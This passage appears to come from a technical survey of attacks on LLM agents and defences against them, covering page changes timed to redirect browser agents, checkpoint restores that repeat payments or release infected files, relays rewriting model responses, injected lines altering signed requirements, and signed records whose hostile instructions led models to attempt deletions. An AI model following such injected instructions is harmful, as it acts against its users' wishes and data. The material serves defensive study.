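The gap is longer for agents that operate a web browser, because the model often takes 5 to 15 seconds to plan each click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the problem exactly. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent captures it, and s_u its state when the agent acts. Bind(a, s) is the button or value that an action a refers to when the page is in state s. The agent is vulnerable if

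s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Because the page has changed, the same action now has a different target. The attacker in this study controls the website and can time its changes, but can't alter the agent or its instructions.

Jiang and colleagues tested three kinds of change:

- *Layout*: a subscription pop-up covers the "Continue Reading" button, so the agent's click lands on "Subscribe Now".
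- *Data*: the user allows a ticket purchase up to $600. The agent reads a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks.
- *Expiry*: a one-time password runs out before the agent submits it. If every new password also runs out, the agent may never log in.

The study tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages that changed on a fixed schedule and five live websites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance. The error occurred in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case, including every data and expiry case. The 15 exceptions were all layout changes, with three agents that select a button by its identity in the page's code rather than its position on the screen.

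These figures describe what happens when a page changes during planning, not how often pages change. Some of the criteria are also strict. On Yahoo Finance, an agent fails if it reports a share price that has since changed, a mistake that a person reading the price aloud could easily make too.

The defence that Jiang and colleagues propose is a check just before each action:

1. When the agent captures the page, the software starts to record changes to its text, structure and layout.
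2. The model plans its next action.
3. Just before the action, the software looks at the record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

They added the check to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. Without the check, the error occurred in every case, even when a prompt told the model to be careful about page updates. The check prevented the error in every run. It added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the check and the action.

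An attacker can still try to hit that remaining gap. Suppose that planning time is equally likely to take any value between a and b seconds, and that the gap lasts w seconds. The attacker chooses one moment to change the page. A change during planning leaves a record, and a change after the click is too late, so the attacker's best chance is

w ÷ (b − a) = 0.13 ÷ (15 − 10) = 2.6%

for planning times of 10 to 15 seconds. In 1,000 trials with the change fixed at 13 seconds, the attack worked twice. In another 1,000 with random timing, it worked three times. Both rates are about a tenth of the calculated maximum, but a malicious site that thousands of agents visit would still succeed now and then.

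The check may also stop agents from finishing legitimate tasks, because almost any change cancels the action, even a new advertisement. The study counts the errors prevented but doesn't report how many tasks were completed. On a page that updates a price every few seconds, an agent that plans for ten seconds might rarely get to click. The check can't detect a change that doesn't appear on the page, either. If a shop raises the price on its server but leaves the old one on display, the record stays empty and the agent buys at the wrong price.

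### Deciding whether to call a tool again

When hours or days have passed, the agent can call the tool again if it recognises that the old output may be out of date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents do this with a dataset called TicToc. It has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, from stock markets to airline baggage rules. In each conversation, the agent has already fetched some information, and the user's last message asks for something that depends on it.

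Each conversation comes in three versions that differ only in the time before that last message. In fast-changing scenarios, the typical gaps are 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours. In slow-changing ones, they are 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or call the tool again, and Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions with clear judgements.

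They score a model by the average of two shares:

score = ½ × (share of calls made where people wanted one + share of direct answers where people wanted none)

A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, because it gets 100% on one share and 0% on the other. A model that never calls the tool also scores 50%, as does one that guesses.

Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation are identical, so the best of 18 models scored only just above 55%. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called the tool more often once they had timestamps, whether or not people wanted a call. Cheng and colleagues also tried stating the elapsed time directly, for example that two minutes had passed. This added at most a few points for a few models, so subtracting one timestamp from another can't be the main difficulty.

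The models may not have taken time into account. When Cheng and colleagues searched the written reasoning of six Qwen3 models, they found a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when similar amounts of time had passed, as if they were using the number of messages to estimate the information's age.

An agent with an old approval in its transcript may not check again, even when the approval's date is visible. Similarly, GPT-5.5 often went ahead in ReplayBench despite a visible age label.

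The models in TicToc date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. GPT-6 Sol used event times well in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but it never had to decide whether to ask for a new report, so those tests don't show whether current models would do better on TicToc.

Training improves this skill more reliably than prompting. In TicToc, a general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect, and a detailed prompt with example rules helped mainly advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini. Cheng and colleagues trained five open models on the human judgements, and all five improved greatly on scenarios that weren't in the training data. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to use timestamps in the prompt to choose actions such as refreshing a cache, and it reached 98.9% accuracy. Even so, they recommend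 ordinary code for simple expiry rules, since a program can compare an age with a limit without training.

### Payments that repeat after a restore

Agent software saves checkpoints so that an agent can recover from a crash or try a different approach. Restoring one rewinds the agent's memory but not the services it has used. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how an attacker can exploit this:

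1. A user asks the agent to pay Bob $500.
2. The agent makes up a random reference number and sends the payment, and the bank carries it out.
3. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
4. The software restores a checkpoint from before the payment.
5. The agent makes up a new reference number and pays again. The bank finds no earlier payment with that number, so Bob receives another $500.

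The reference number is an idempotency key, so it prevents a duplicate only if the retry uses the same number. A conventional program that restarts from a checkpoint can usually repeat its request exactly, but a language model writes the request again from scratch. Even with the setting meant to make its output repeatable, small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated bank, using the coding agent Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The test used one model and one set-up, in which the model chose the key after the checkpoint. If the software had chosen the key beforehand and saved it in the checkpoint, the retry would have used the same key.

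A restored checkpoint can also bring back authority that the agent has already used. In one example, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives and uses a single-use token. A malicious employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval, so that it holds the token again with no memory of having used it. The employee tells it to delete another customer's data. The token's signature is still valid. The simulated service allowed both attempts when it checked only the signature, but rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used tokens.

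ACRFence, the defence they propose, is a proxy between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log, and the proxy responds in one of three ways:

- If the call has the same purpose and differs only in details such as the reference number, the proxy returns the logged response and doesn't run the call again. Zheng and colleagues call this replay, here meant as a protection.
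- If the purpose differs, for example because the recipient has changed, the proxy blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task, called a fork.
- If the call would reuse a spent token, the proxy tells the agent before it makes the call.

They haven't built it. The language model that compares the calls could compare them incorrectly, or an attacker could manipulate it. A crash after the bank pays but before the proxy writes its log entry would also leave nothing to compare.

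Changing the order of the payment and the log entry doesn't remove that gap. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both orders on 96 workflows that sent payments or messages or changed resources. Each test included a failure between the two steps. An agent that acted first usually repeated the action after recovery, while one that recorded first usually skipped an action that had never happened. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first.

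### Checkpoints that restore only part of an agent

An agent's state is spread over its conversation, its files, its running programs and the services it uses, and most checkpoints cover only some of these. After a restore, the covered parts are as old as the checkpoint, other parts may be newer or older, and outside services are in their present state. Wu and colleagues built attacks in which every part of the restored agent's state was genuine but the combination was wrong.

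In an attack on the agent Hermes, the user wants to remove malware from a program and then release the program. The attacker has written a skill, a set of instructions that the user adds to the agent. Hermes saves the infected files before it edits them. It then removes the malware and scans the cleaned files, which pass. The skill then causes an error, and the user rolls back to the saved files. This restores the infected files but keeps the record of the passed scan, so Hermes releases the infected program as verified.

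This is misbinding, although no message was replayed. If the scan tool signed its result together with a hash of the files it scanned, the release step could recompute the hash from the files on disk and find that it differs from the signed one.

In another attack, the coding agent Cline is moving a company's mailboxes and has permission to create a forwarding rule for a test mailbox. It creates the rule, then selects a real mailbox for a harmless inspection. A malicious tool causes a failure during the inspection, and the user restores the task history to the point before the rule existed. Cline creates the rule again, but the mail service still has the real mailbox selected, so the rule forwards real emails. Naming the test mailbox in the request would have prevented this.

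To measure how common such mixtures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five systems with the model DeepSeek-v4, restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run, and looked for five kinds of failure:

- *Missing state*: the checkpoint leaves out something inside the agent that it needs later.
- *Mismatched parts*: the checkpoint combines parts from different moments.
- *Changed world*: the restored memory depends on something outside the agent that has since changed.
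- *Different rerun*: the agent repeats a step and gets a different result that matters to the task.
- *Forgotten action*: an action's outside effect remains, but the agent no longer has a record of it.

The figures give the number of runs, out of 347, with each failure:

| System | Missing state | Mismatched parts | Changed world | Different rerun | Forgotten action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
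| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |

E2B saves the files and memory of a whole virtual machine together, which explains why it had no cases of missing state or mismatched parts. But it can't save anything outside the machine, so the other three failures remain. Forgotten actions, which cause duplicate payments, occurred in only 2.3% of all runs, mainly because few of the tasks acted on outside services. An agent that handles payments all day would have many more opportunities for this failure.

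Most of these failures aren't attacks. Wu and colleagues counted a failure if it affected anything that could make the task fail or change its outcome, so their count includes ordinary mistakes. They then used a malicious skill to build attacks on 30 of the confirmed failures, and all 30 worked. That attacker can steer the agent's instructions, which is different from controlling the route between tool and agent.

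### One approval that several processes use

The duplicate payments in the ACRFence test depended on a language model writing a new reference number. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, found similar faults in tests without any model. Khan checked five frameworks against six properties that recovery should have, including that each action takes effect at most once and each approval counts only once.

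Each framework behaved differently. LangGraph 1.2.9 ran completed work only once when the agent paused for approval, but repeated recorded work when Khan killed the process. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes without running completed work again, but version 1.15.2 ran it again. The version of pydantic-graph that Khan tested couldn't resume at all after a crash in the middle of a step. LlamaIndex Workflows repeats earlier steps, but its documentation says developers should make them safe to repeat. A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another could therefore introduce duplicate payments without changing the workflow's logic.

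Khan also tested what happens when several processes try to continue from the same approval. The framework refused the later attempts when the processes tried one after another, but not reliably when they tried simultaneously. In 36 of 40 simultaneous test settings, every process carried out the approved action, and in the other four at least 93% did. Two processes on separate machines duplicated the action in all ten trials. Each process had read that the approval was unused before another could mark it as used, and this could happen for longer when the approved step took longer to run.

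To fix this, Khan made each process claim the approval in shared storage before running anything. In each of ten trials, exactly one process went ahead and the storage rejected the others. Khan worked alone and hadn't yet released the test code, so other researchers still have to confirm these results.

Some cases also need more information in the message. Suppose an agent pauses for approval, receives "yes" and continues, and then an identical "yes" arrives for the same pause. The second "yes" may be a network duplicate, which should have no effect, or the user may want a second branch in which the action runs again. Khan proves that no software can handle both cases correctly if the messages are identical. A fixed rule treats the two cases alike, so it is wrong in one, and a rule that chooses at random is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Adding a marker, such as an idempotency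 key, solves this by distinguishing a retry from a new request.

### Conditional writes and idempotency keys

A conditional write takes effect only if the record is still at the version the agent read, which protects against changes made since then. An idempotency key keeps a request from taking effect twice if the agent repeats it.

Suppose a payment system holds the record of invoice 88, a $500 bill from Bob. The record is at version 7, and the invoice has approval. The agent reads the record and sends this request: pay invoice 88 if the record is still at version 7, with the key `invoice-88`. The payment system then does the following as one indivisible operation, so that nothing else can change the record in between:

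1. If it has already stored a result under the key `invoice-88`, it returns that result and stops.
2. If the record isn't at version 7, it refuses the request.
3. Otherwise it pays the invoice, raises the version to 8 and stores the result under the key.

If the owner withdraws approval just before the request arrives, the record moves to version 8 and the system refuses to pay. If the system pays but its reply gets lost, the agent can send the same request again and receive the original result. The system has to check the key before it compares versions. Otherwise the retry would find version 8 and fail, and the agent might conclude that the payment hadn't gone through.

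The key also has to stay the same after a checkpoint is restored. The software can derive it from the invoice number, so that an agent with no memory of the payment still sends the same key. Deriving the key from the amount and the payee would be unsafe, because the system would treat two genuine $500 bills from Bob as one.

The payment system has to enforce both rules itself, because a check anywhere else happens at a different moment from the payment. A gateway could read version 7, and the owner could then withdraw approval before the gateway forwards the request. Tool fusing and the browser check shorten such gaps to 0.07 and 0.13 seconds but do not close them. Two gateways could also read version 7 at the same time and both forward a payment, much as Khan's processes all used one approval. A gateway's record of payments, like its record of used nonces, would also have to survive a restore.

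For web pages, the browser would have to enforce the condition. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an agent could submit a click with a description of the expected button, which the browser would perform only if the description still matched. Current browsers don't offer this, and it would cover only what is on the page. The shop's server would still have to check the price.

A condition can protect only against changes that the system enforcing it can detect. If the approval is in a staff directory and the money is in a bank, withdrawing the approval doesn't change the version of any record at the bank. The two systems then have to commit the change together, or the bank has to check the directory while processing the payment and accept a short gap between the check and the transfer.

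A conditional write also does not correct a wrong choice of target. If the agent chooses the wrong invoice and that invoice's version is still current, the system would pay it, as it would with a plain state epoch.

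## Prototypes that check context, order and single use before an action

A conditional write or an idempotency key works only if the system that carries out the action supports it. Several research prototypes use separate software to run similar checks on a signed message before the agent or the outside system acts on it.

### Signed session, turn, request and action

Luo and colleagues designed sign-c for the link between an agent and the company that runs its model, where a relay can read and rewrite every message. In one demonstration, the coding agent Claude Code fixes a bug in the web framework Django. The model's answer includes a line that makes untrusted text safe to display. The relay changes that line so that it leaves the text as it was. The agent applies the edit, and all the unit tests still pass.

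sign-c adds a gateway on the provider's side and a small program, called a shim, beside the agent. For each response the gateway signs

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s is the session, t the turn, q the request and c the action. H is a hash, and κ reduces a message to a standard form. For an action, that form keeps the ordered tool calls, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the model's reason for stopping. The shim then does the following:

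1. It looks up the provider's key and signing policy, which it received in advance.
2. If the policy requires a signature and the response has none, it rejects the response.
3. It computes b again from its own record of the session, turn and request, and from the action it received.
4. It passes the action to the agent only if the signature is valid for exactly that b.

If the shim has no advance copy of the policy, a relay could remove the signature and falsely report that the provider never signs. The key and policy must therefore reach the shim by a route that the relay doesn't control. The scheme also depends on the gateway and the shim, which hold the private keys.

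Luo and colleagues ran 353 altered responses from programming exercises and 58 from Django tasks through the shim, which rejected them all. In a separate benchmark, it accepted all 694 unaltered responses. The shim took a median of 2.97 milliseconds, compared with 17.8 seconds for the model to respond. These attacks changed the content of responses but not their timing, so the results don't measure how well the session and turn fields stop replay.

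To protect tool outputs in the same way, the tool would take the provider's place and sign

b = ⟨session, turn, H(request), H(output)⟩

An approval from turn 3 would then fail in turn 5, even if the agent had asked the same question both times. Turn numbers are easy to guess, so an attacker could try preplay, which means sending the tool a question early and saving the signed answer for a later turn. The shim also signs outgoing requests, which prevents this if the tool checks those signatures.

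A signature on a tool's output would have to cover more than it does in sign-c, which leaves the model's explanatory prose unsigned because the agent doesn't execute it. A model reads all of a tool's output as evidence, so the signature would have to cover all of it, and benign reformatting would then cause more rejections. Each tool would also need its own key and policy.

If an agent calls three tools in one turn, all three outputs have the same turn number, so a relay can still choose their order. A late first reply to an open request would also pass, as it would with call-ID binding.

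### One use per payment mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent pay with a mandate, a signed authorisation that expires. In *ZERO-TRUST RUNTIME VERIFICATION FOR AGENTIC PAYMENT PROTOCOLS*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out that the specification doesn't require anyone to reject a mandate that is reused before it expires. The specification also leaves each deployment to check that the mandate is for the merchant requesting payment.

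Their verifier is a gateway in front of the merchant. Each mandate contains a timestamp, a nonce and a hash of its context,

H_ctx = SHA256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

where SHA256 is a standard hash function and ‖ joins pieces of text. For each request, the verifier goes through these steps:

1. Reject the mandate if its signature is invalid.
2. Reject it if it is older than the window, which is 60 seconds in their design.
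3. Compute the context hash from the incoming request, and reject the mandate if its own hash differs.
4. Store the nonce if it isn't already in the registry, as one indivisible operation. Reject the mandate if the nonce was already there.
5. Forward the request to the merchant.

Step 4 is a single operation in which the registry writes the nonce only if it is absent and reports whether it did so, so only one copy of a mandate can succeed. If the check and the write were separate, two copies could both pass the check before the nonce was written, as happened with the shared approval in Khan's tests. Verifiers that share the work also need a common registry, because two separate registries could each accept a copy before they synchronise.

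Lan and colleagues tested the verifier in a simulation with a mock merchant. Checks on the signature and expiry time alone stopped none of the attacks, while the full verifier stopped them all with no false alarms. Either of the added checks was insufficient without the other:

- The nonce check stopped a repeated purchase but let through a mandate sent to a different merchant, because that was the first use of its nonce.
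- The context check stopped the redirected mandate but let through the repeated purchase, because the context was the same both times.

At 10,000 requests a second, verification took about 3.8 milliseconds, most of it spent checking the signature. The registry's memory use levelled off at about 12 megabytes, but this figure is probably too low because the test lasted only ten seconds, so the registry could hold at most 100,000 nonces. At the same rate, a 60-second window would hold 600,000 nonces and use about 72 megabytes, which is still modest for a server.

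Step 2 of the published procedure rejects old mandates but not ones dated in the future. If a faulty clock stamps a mandate ten minutes ahead, the verifier accepts it for 11 minutes. The registry keeps the nonce for only 60 seconds after its first use, so a second payment with the same mandate would succeed after that. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports the same kind of flaw in its own prototype, where a record dated 600 seconds ahead passed the freshness check because its calculated age was negative. The fix was to reject anything dated more than 5 seconds ahead.

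As with one-shot tickets, the verifier refuses a retry if the payment fails after step 4, even though no money has moved.

These checks depend on the verifier, its clock and its registry, and on every payment request passing through the verifier. A mandate still passes if an attacker holds it back for 50 seconds, or if a manipulated agent obtained it for the wrong purchase. Lan and colleagues acknowledge the second limit.

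### A chain of receipts and a single-use permit

In larger systems, several programs change a request before it takes effect. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a gateway that approves a payment to a merchant identified by a short name. An adapter must then replace the name with an account number, and a compromised adapter can insert the attacker's. The adapter's signature is still valid, and a permit issued after this step would match the attacker's payment.

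Their prototype links the steps with three kinds of signed object:

- An *envelope* contains the task's context, the proposed action, the identity of the program that produced it and a sequence number.
- A *transition receipt* contains the hashes of the envelope that a program received and the one it produced, a list of the fields it changed and the evidence for each change.
- A *permit* names the user, the agent and the task. It also contains hashes of the final action and of the whole chain, the current policy version, an expiry time, a nonce and an idempotency key.

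The chain begins with a signed grant that limits what the task may do. If the adapter replaces a name with an account number, it must attach a trusted directory's signed statement that the two belong together. A verifier checks the whole chain and issues the permit. The last program, called the sink, checks the permit again, marks its nonce as used and commits the effect.

Different checks catch different kinds of interference:

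| Interference | What the software finds |
|---|---|
| Reordered links | The sequence numbers are wrong, and a receipt's input hash differs from the previous output |
| Truncated chain | The chain is shorter than the policy requires, or its numbers have a gap |
| Replayed permit | The sink has already recorded the nonce |
| Retry with a new nonce | The idempotency key is already in use, so the sink returns the earlier outcome |
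| Outdated permit | The expiry time, policy version or revocation list no longer allows the action |

The sink makes the last comparison immediately before it acts, so a grant that someone revoked after the verifier's decision still fails.

The sequence numbers cover the processing of one request, not the tool outputs that the model read before it proposed an action. In the budget-file example, an approval that arrives after the revocation could enter the chain as an ordinary input. CONTINUITY has a separate rule that lets a value from a tool fill a protected field only if a trusted validator signs a release for that exact value, source, task and field. The validator would have to confirm that the approval was still valid, unless the revocation had also reached the sink.

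Zheng and Yang ran 2,560 attacks, testing 20 variants of 32 faults in each of four areas of work. None of the attacks caused a harmful effect under the full system, but 65.6% did under the best incomplete version, which combined a gateway with a permit for the final action but didn't verify what happened in between. The full system also completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision. The median time from the first signed step to the final effect was 7.17 milliseconds.

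The 20 variants differ in names and amounts but have the same fault, and 65.6% is exactly 84 of the 128 combinations of fault and area. That figure therefore measures how many of the chosen faults the incomplete version had no check for, not how often real attacks would succeed. No language model took part in the test. The faults include reused nonces, duplicate retries and revoked grants, but none that only swaps or drops whole links, so the zero result is little evidence that the checks for swapped and dropped links work.

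The simulated sink also keeps its records in the same memory as the simulated outside world, so the tests don't cover a crash between an action and its record, which is the failure Wu and colleagues studied. Like the payment verifier, the design fails if an agent can reach the outside world without going through the sink.

CONTINUITY depends on the issuer of the grant, the directory, the validators, the verifier and the sink. Zheng and Yang note that integrity does not guarantee semantic correctness. For example, if the directory links a merchant's name to the wrong account, every later check passes and the money goes to that account.

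### Wrong requirements with valid signatures

*Signed but Not Safe* measures how often such an error occurs when a language model prepares the content that software then signs. A user's request contains mandatory requirements, for example on access rights or payments. One agent extracts each requirement as a word-for-word quotation and a rule that a program can check. Software signs the list, called a manifest. Other agents propose a decision, and a program checks it against the manifest. If the decision breaks a rule, the agents get one chance to repair it before the system refuses to act.

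The main test used 48 artificial tasks with the model Qwen3-8B, and 36 of them with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. In one attack, a relay weakened or removed a requirement after the software had built the manifest. In another, the attacker added one line to the text that the first agent read, telling it to withdraw, rewrite or omit a requirement. The figures give the share of runs that ended in a decision violating the user's original requirements:

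| Model | Manifest | No attack | Changed in transit | Injected before signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Unsigned | 14.6% | 79.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Signed | 14.6% | 0% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Unsigned | 11.1% | 50.0% | 80.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Signed | 11.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | Unsigned | 16.7% | 91.7% | 100% |
| gemma-4-12b | Signed | 16.7% | 0% | 97.2% |

Signing eliminated the violations caused by changes in transit, but it did this by stopping the work. With Qwen3-8B, 97.9% of the runs with such changes ended in a refusal, and none produced a correct decision. So an attacker who can't falsify requirements can still prevent the agents from acting.

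The signature did not protect against the injected line. In that test, every wrong decision from a signed manifest came from a manifest that was already wrong when the software signed it. The software checked that each quotation appeared in the request, but the request already included the attacker's line. The study attributes the gap between 80.6% and 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b to variation in later responses. The gap isn't a benefit of signing, since both versions started from the same extracted requirements.

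Errors also occurred without an attacker. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B's system a correct manifest, violations fell from 14.6% to zero, so the extraction step caused the errors that remained after checking. These are small models, and larger ones may extract requirements more reliably. In a 12-task trial with GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, the injected line raised violations from 8.3% to 75.0%.

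The researchers then tried a set of checks between extraction and signing, such as a search for words like "must" that no extracted requirement covered. The checks blocked every violation from the injected line, but they also refused 45.8% of legitimate requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. The attacks used fixed templates, and the researchers wrote the word lists with those templates in mind, so attacks worded differently might get through.

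A tool can make the same error if it uses a language model to read a contract or an email and then signs its answer.

### Signed records with hostile instructions

A signer can also copy its source correctly and still pass on an attack. *Instruction Self-Arbitration* tested this with records that contained an attacker's text but were signed by a legitimate program. When such a record contained an instruction to carry out a forbidden action, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 each attempted it in all 100 trials, and GPT-5-nano did so in 62% of trials.

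In a later experiment, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in a sandbox with real files. Software outside the model checked the authentication tag, age and nonce of each record before the model could read that record. A second check allowed a deletion only if the agent's software held a token for the folder concerned, and the model never saw this token.

The first check rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned. These trials ended before any model ran, so they confirm that the software follows its rules but don't measure how well it would withstand an attacker who looks for gaps. The wording of a rule mattered in 34 attempts where the path was inside the permitted folder but linked to a place outside it. A check that only compared the text of the path would have allowed all 34, but the stricter check followed the link first and refused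 them.

Signed records with hostile instructions passed the first check as designed. The results then depended on the token:

| Signed record asks for | Trials | Deletion attempts | Trials with a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deletion, with no token | 150 | 123 | 0 |
| A deletion outside the permitted folder, including by link | 108 | 86 | 0 |
| A deletion inside the permitted folder | 42 | 41 | 31 |

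In the 31 successful trials, the record was authentic and fresh, the nonce was new and the token covered the folder. The software could not detect that the user hadn't wanted the deletion. The 74% rate may be low, because a limit on response length cut off some of Claude's calls. With a higher limit, 36 of 42 trials ended in a deletion.

The trials used only 16 different hostile texts, so the percentage is weak evidence about other wordings. The figures come from the second version of the paper, which corrected the headline results of the first, and its author has released no code or data. The qualitative result doesn't depend on these figures. It follows from the design, because a token for a folder permits every deletion in it. A narrower token, for one named file and one task, would limit what an attacker could get deleted.

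### Comparison with an independent source

If a signed output may already have been wrong or outdated when the tool signed it, an agent can compare it with a second source. For instance, before sharing the budget file, the agent could query both the permissions tool and the server that stores the file. None of these prototypes compares outputs from separate tools, so the only support for this approach comes from reasoning and related experiments.

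For outdated answers, there is a simple condition. Suppose source i answers from records that are aᵢ minutes old, and the owner revoked approval r minutes ago. At least one source reports the revocation only if

min(a₁, a₂, …) < r

In the example, the owner revokes approval at 9:20 and the agent asks at 9:30, so r is 10. If the permissions tool's records are 30 minutes old and the server's are 2 minutes old, the answers differ and the agent can stop. If both are 30 minutes old, both show the approval as still valid, and their agreement makes the agent more confident in a false conclusion.

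A majority vote is a poor rule here. With three sources, two outdated approvals would outvote the one source that knows of the revocation. It is safer to stop if any source reports a revocation, though a single faulty source can then block the agent. Suppose, for illustration, that each source is outdated 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among three misses a revocation with probability

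3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

whereas the stricter rule misses it only if all three are outdated, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.1%.

Both figures assume that the sources fail independently. If all three replies pass through one proxy that delays them all 2% of the time, the stricter rule fails in at least 2% of cases, about 20 times as often as before. An attacker on a shared route can hold back all the updates together without defeating each source. Tools from different companies, with different signing keys, can still fail together if they copy their records from the same database or use the same cache.

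In one condition of *Signed but Not Safe*, another language model checked the proposed decision against the requirements, but it received the same altered copy as the agents. With gpt-oss-20b, 83.3% of runs ended in a violation both with and without this checker. With gemma-4-12b, the checker reduced the rate only from 100% to 94.4%. With Qwen3-8B, it reduced the rate from 91.7% to 52.1%, but it also led to a refusal in 45.8% of runs with no attack.

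The paper also describes MIRROR, a system that sends hashes of a message over several routes and accepts the version that most routes deliver. This can expose a relay that alters the message on one route. But all the routes start from the same sender, so the hashes would match even if the value was already wrong or out of date when the sender issued it.

A useful second source needs its own access to the facts and its own route to the agent. The agent should send each source a new nonce and ask it to sign the time of its records, since otherwise a difference may only mean that one copy is older. Even two honest and independent sources will disagree after each change until both have updated their records. If the agent stops at every disagreement, it will sometimes refuse an action that the owner has just approved.

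## What protocols, products and incident reports show

Ordinary agents don't have these prototypes, so they depend mainly on MCP and the software built around it for protection. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published with the current version in July 2026, reports that monthly downloads of MCP's software kits had recently passed 400 million. Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so this isn't a count of agents, but it means that a gap in MCP affects a lot of software.

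### Unsigned results and self-reported names

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't sign tool outputs. The message formats in its *Overview* (2026) have fields for an id, a method or result, and optional metadata, but none for a signature. The July changes listed in its *Key Changes* (2026) don't include signing either.

A developer can add a signature without changing the protocol, because the metadata field accepts extra entries under a company's own prefix, such as `com.example/signature`. The signature would protect an agent only if the agent's software rejects unsigned results. Otherwise, an attacker who intercepts the result could delete the signature, and the agent would still accept the result.

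Servers should also state their name and version in each result. The protocol doesn't verify these details, and the specification advises developers not to rely on them for security decisions. An agent that connects over HTTP therefore depends on the encrypted connection to identify the server, and that protection ends at any relay that decrypts the traffic.

The July version strengthened two other protections, authorization and tracing. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, authorization determines whether a client may make a call, and tracing records what a system reported about itself. A trace identifier stays with a request through gateways and later calls, which can help an investigator reconstruct the order of events. But the identifier is also unsigned, so a relay that can rewrite messages can rewrite the trace too.

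The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol recommended that clients validate tool results before passing them to the model and that they set a time limit on each call. The time limit caps how long an attacker can delay a reply and still have the agent act on it.

### Request identifiers

The 2024 version of the Model Context Protocol prohibited a client from using the same request id twice within a session. The July 2026 version has no sessions and prohibits reusing an id only while the earlier request with that id is still open.

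This makes accidental replay slightly easier. Suppose an agent asks whether it may share the budget file at 9:00 and again at 9:30, using id 2 both times. If a faulty queue then delivers the 9:00 approval a second time, it matches the open request. Under the 2024 rule, the second question would have needed a new id, and the old reply wouldn't have matched. Neither rule prevents replay by a relay that can rewrite the unsigned id.

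Notifications, the one-way messages a server sends to announce changes, have no id of their own. When a client subscribes to changes, each notification it gets includes the subscription's identifier. This identifier is the same every time, so the client can't use it to detect missing or repeated notifications.

The July version also changed what happens when a connection breaks. Previously, a client could reconnect and receive the messages it had missed. Now the reply is lost, and the client has to send the request again under a new id. This removes one way honest software delivered old outputs, but it creates a risk of duplicate actions. An attacker can let a payment request through and cut the connection before the confirmation returns, so the client sends the request again. Li studied this lost-confirmation fault. Because the second request has a new id, the server can't use the id to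 match it to the first payment.

TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". A tool that moves money therefore needs its own idempotency key, which the agent can send as an ordinary argument.

### Several copies of one server

With sessions gone, each request has to contain everything the server needs to process it. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this lets an operator run several copies of a server behind a simple load balancer, which passes each request to the next copy in turn. Before, all of a client's requests had to reach the same copy, or the copies had to share a store of sessions.

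This makes it harder to keep the records needed to detect replay. Like Lan and colleagues' payment verifiers, the copies need a shared registry of nonces, or each could accept the same signed request. Sequence numbers have a similar problem, because two copies with separate counters can both issue an output numbered 41. An operator who wants either protection has to add back a shared store, though only for nonces or counters.

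The copies may also hold different data. If one has recorded a revocation and another hasn't, an agent that queries twice can receive the revocation first and then a newly signed approval, even though nobody has interfered.

### Caching lifetimes

MCP lets servers attach a lifetime to some results so that clients can reuse them. Specification Enhancement Proposal 2549 (SEP-2549) proposed this for lists of tools, prompts and resources, and for the content of resources (files or records that a client reads by address). Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) adds the result in which a server describes its capabilities. Neither document includes tool call outputs, so they have no standard lifetime.

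A developer who offers a file's permissions as a resource therefore gets a caching rule, while one who offers the same permissions through a tool doesn't. The rule counts from the moment the client receives the result:

fresh while now < t_received + lifetime

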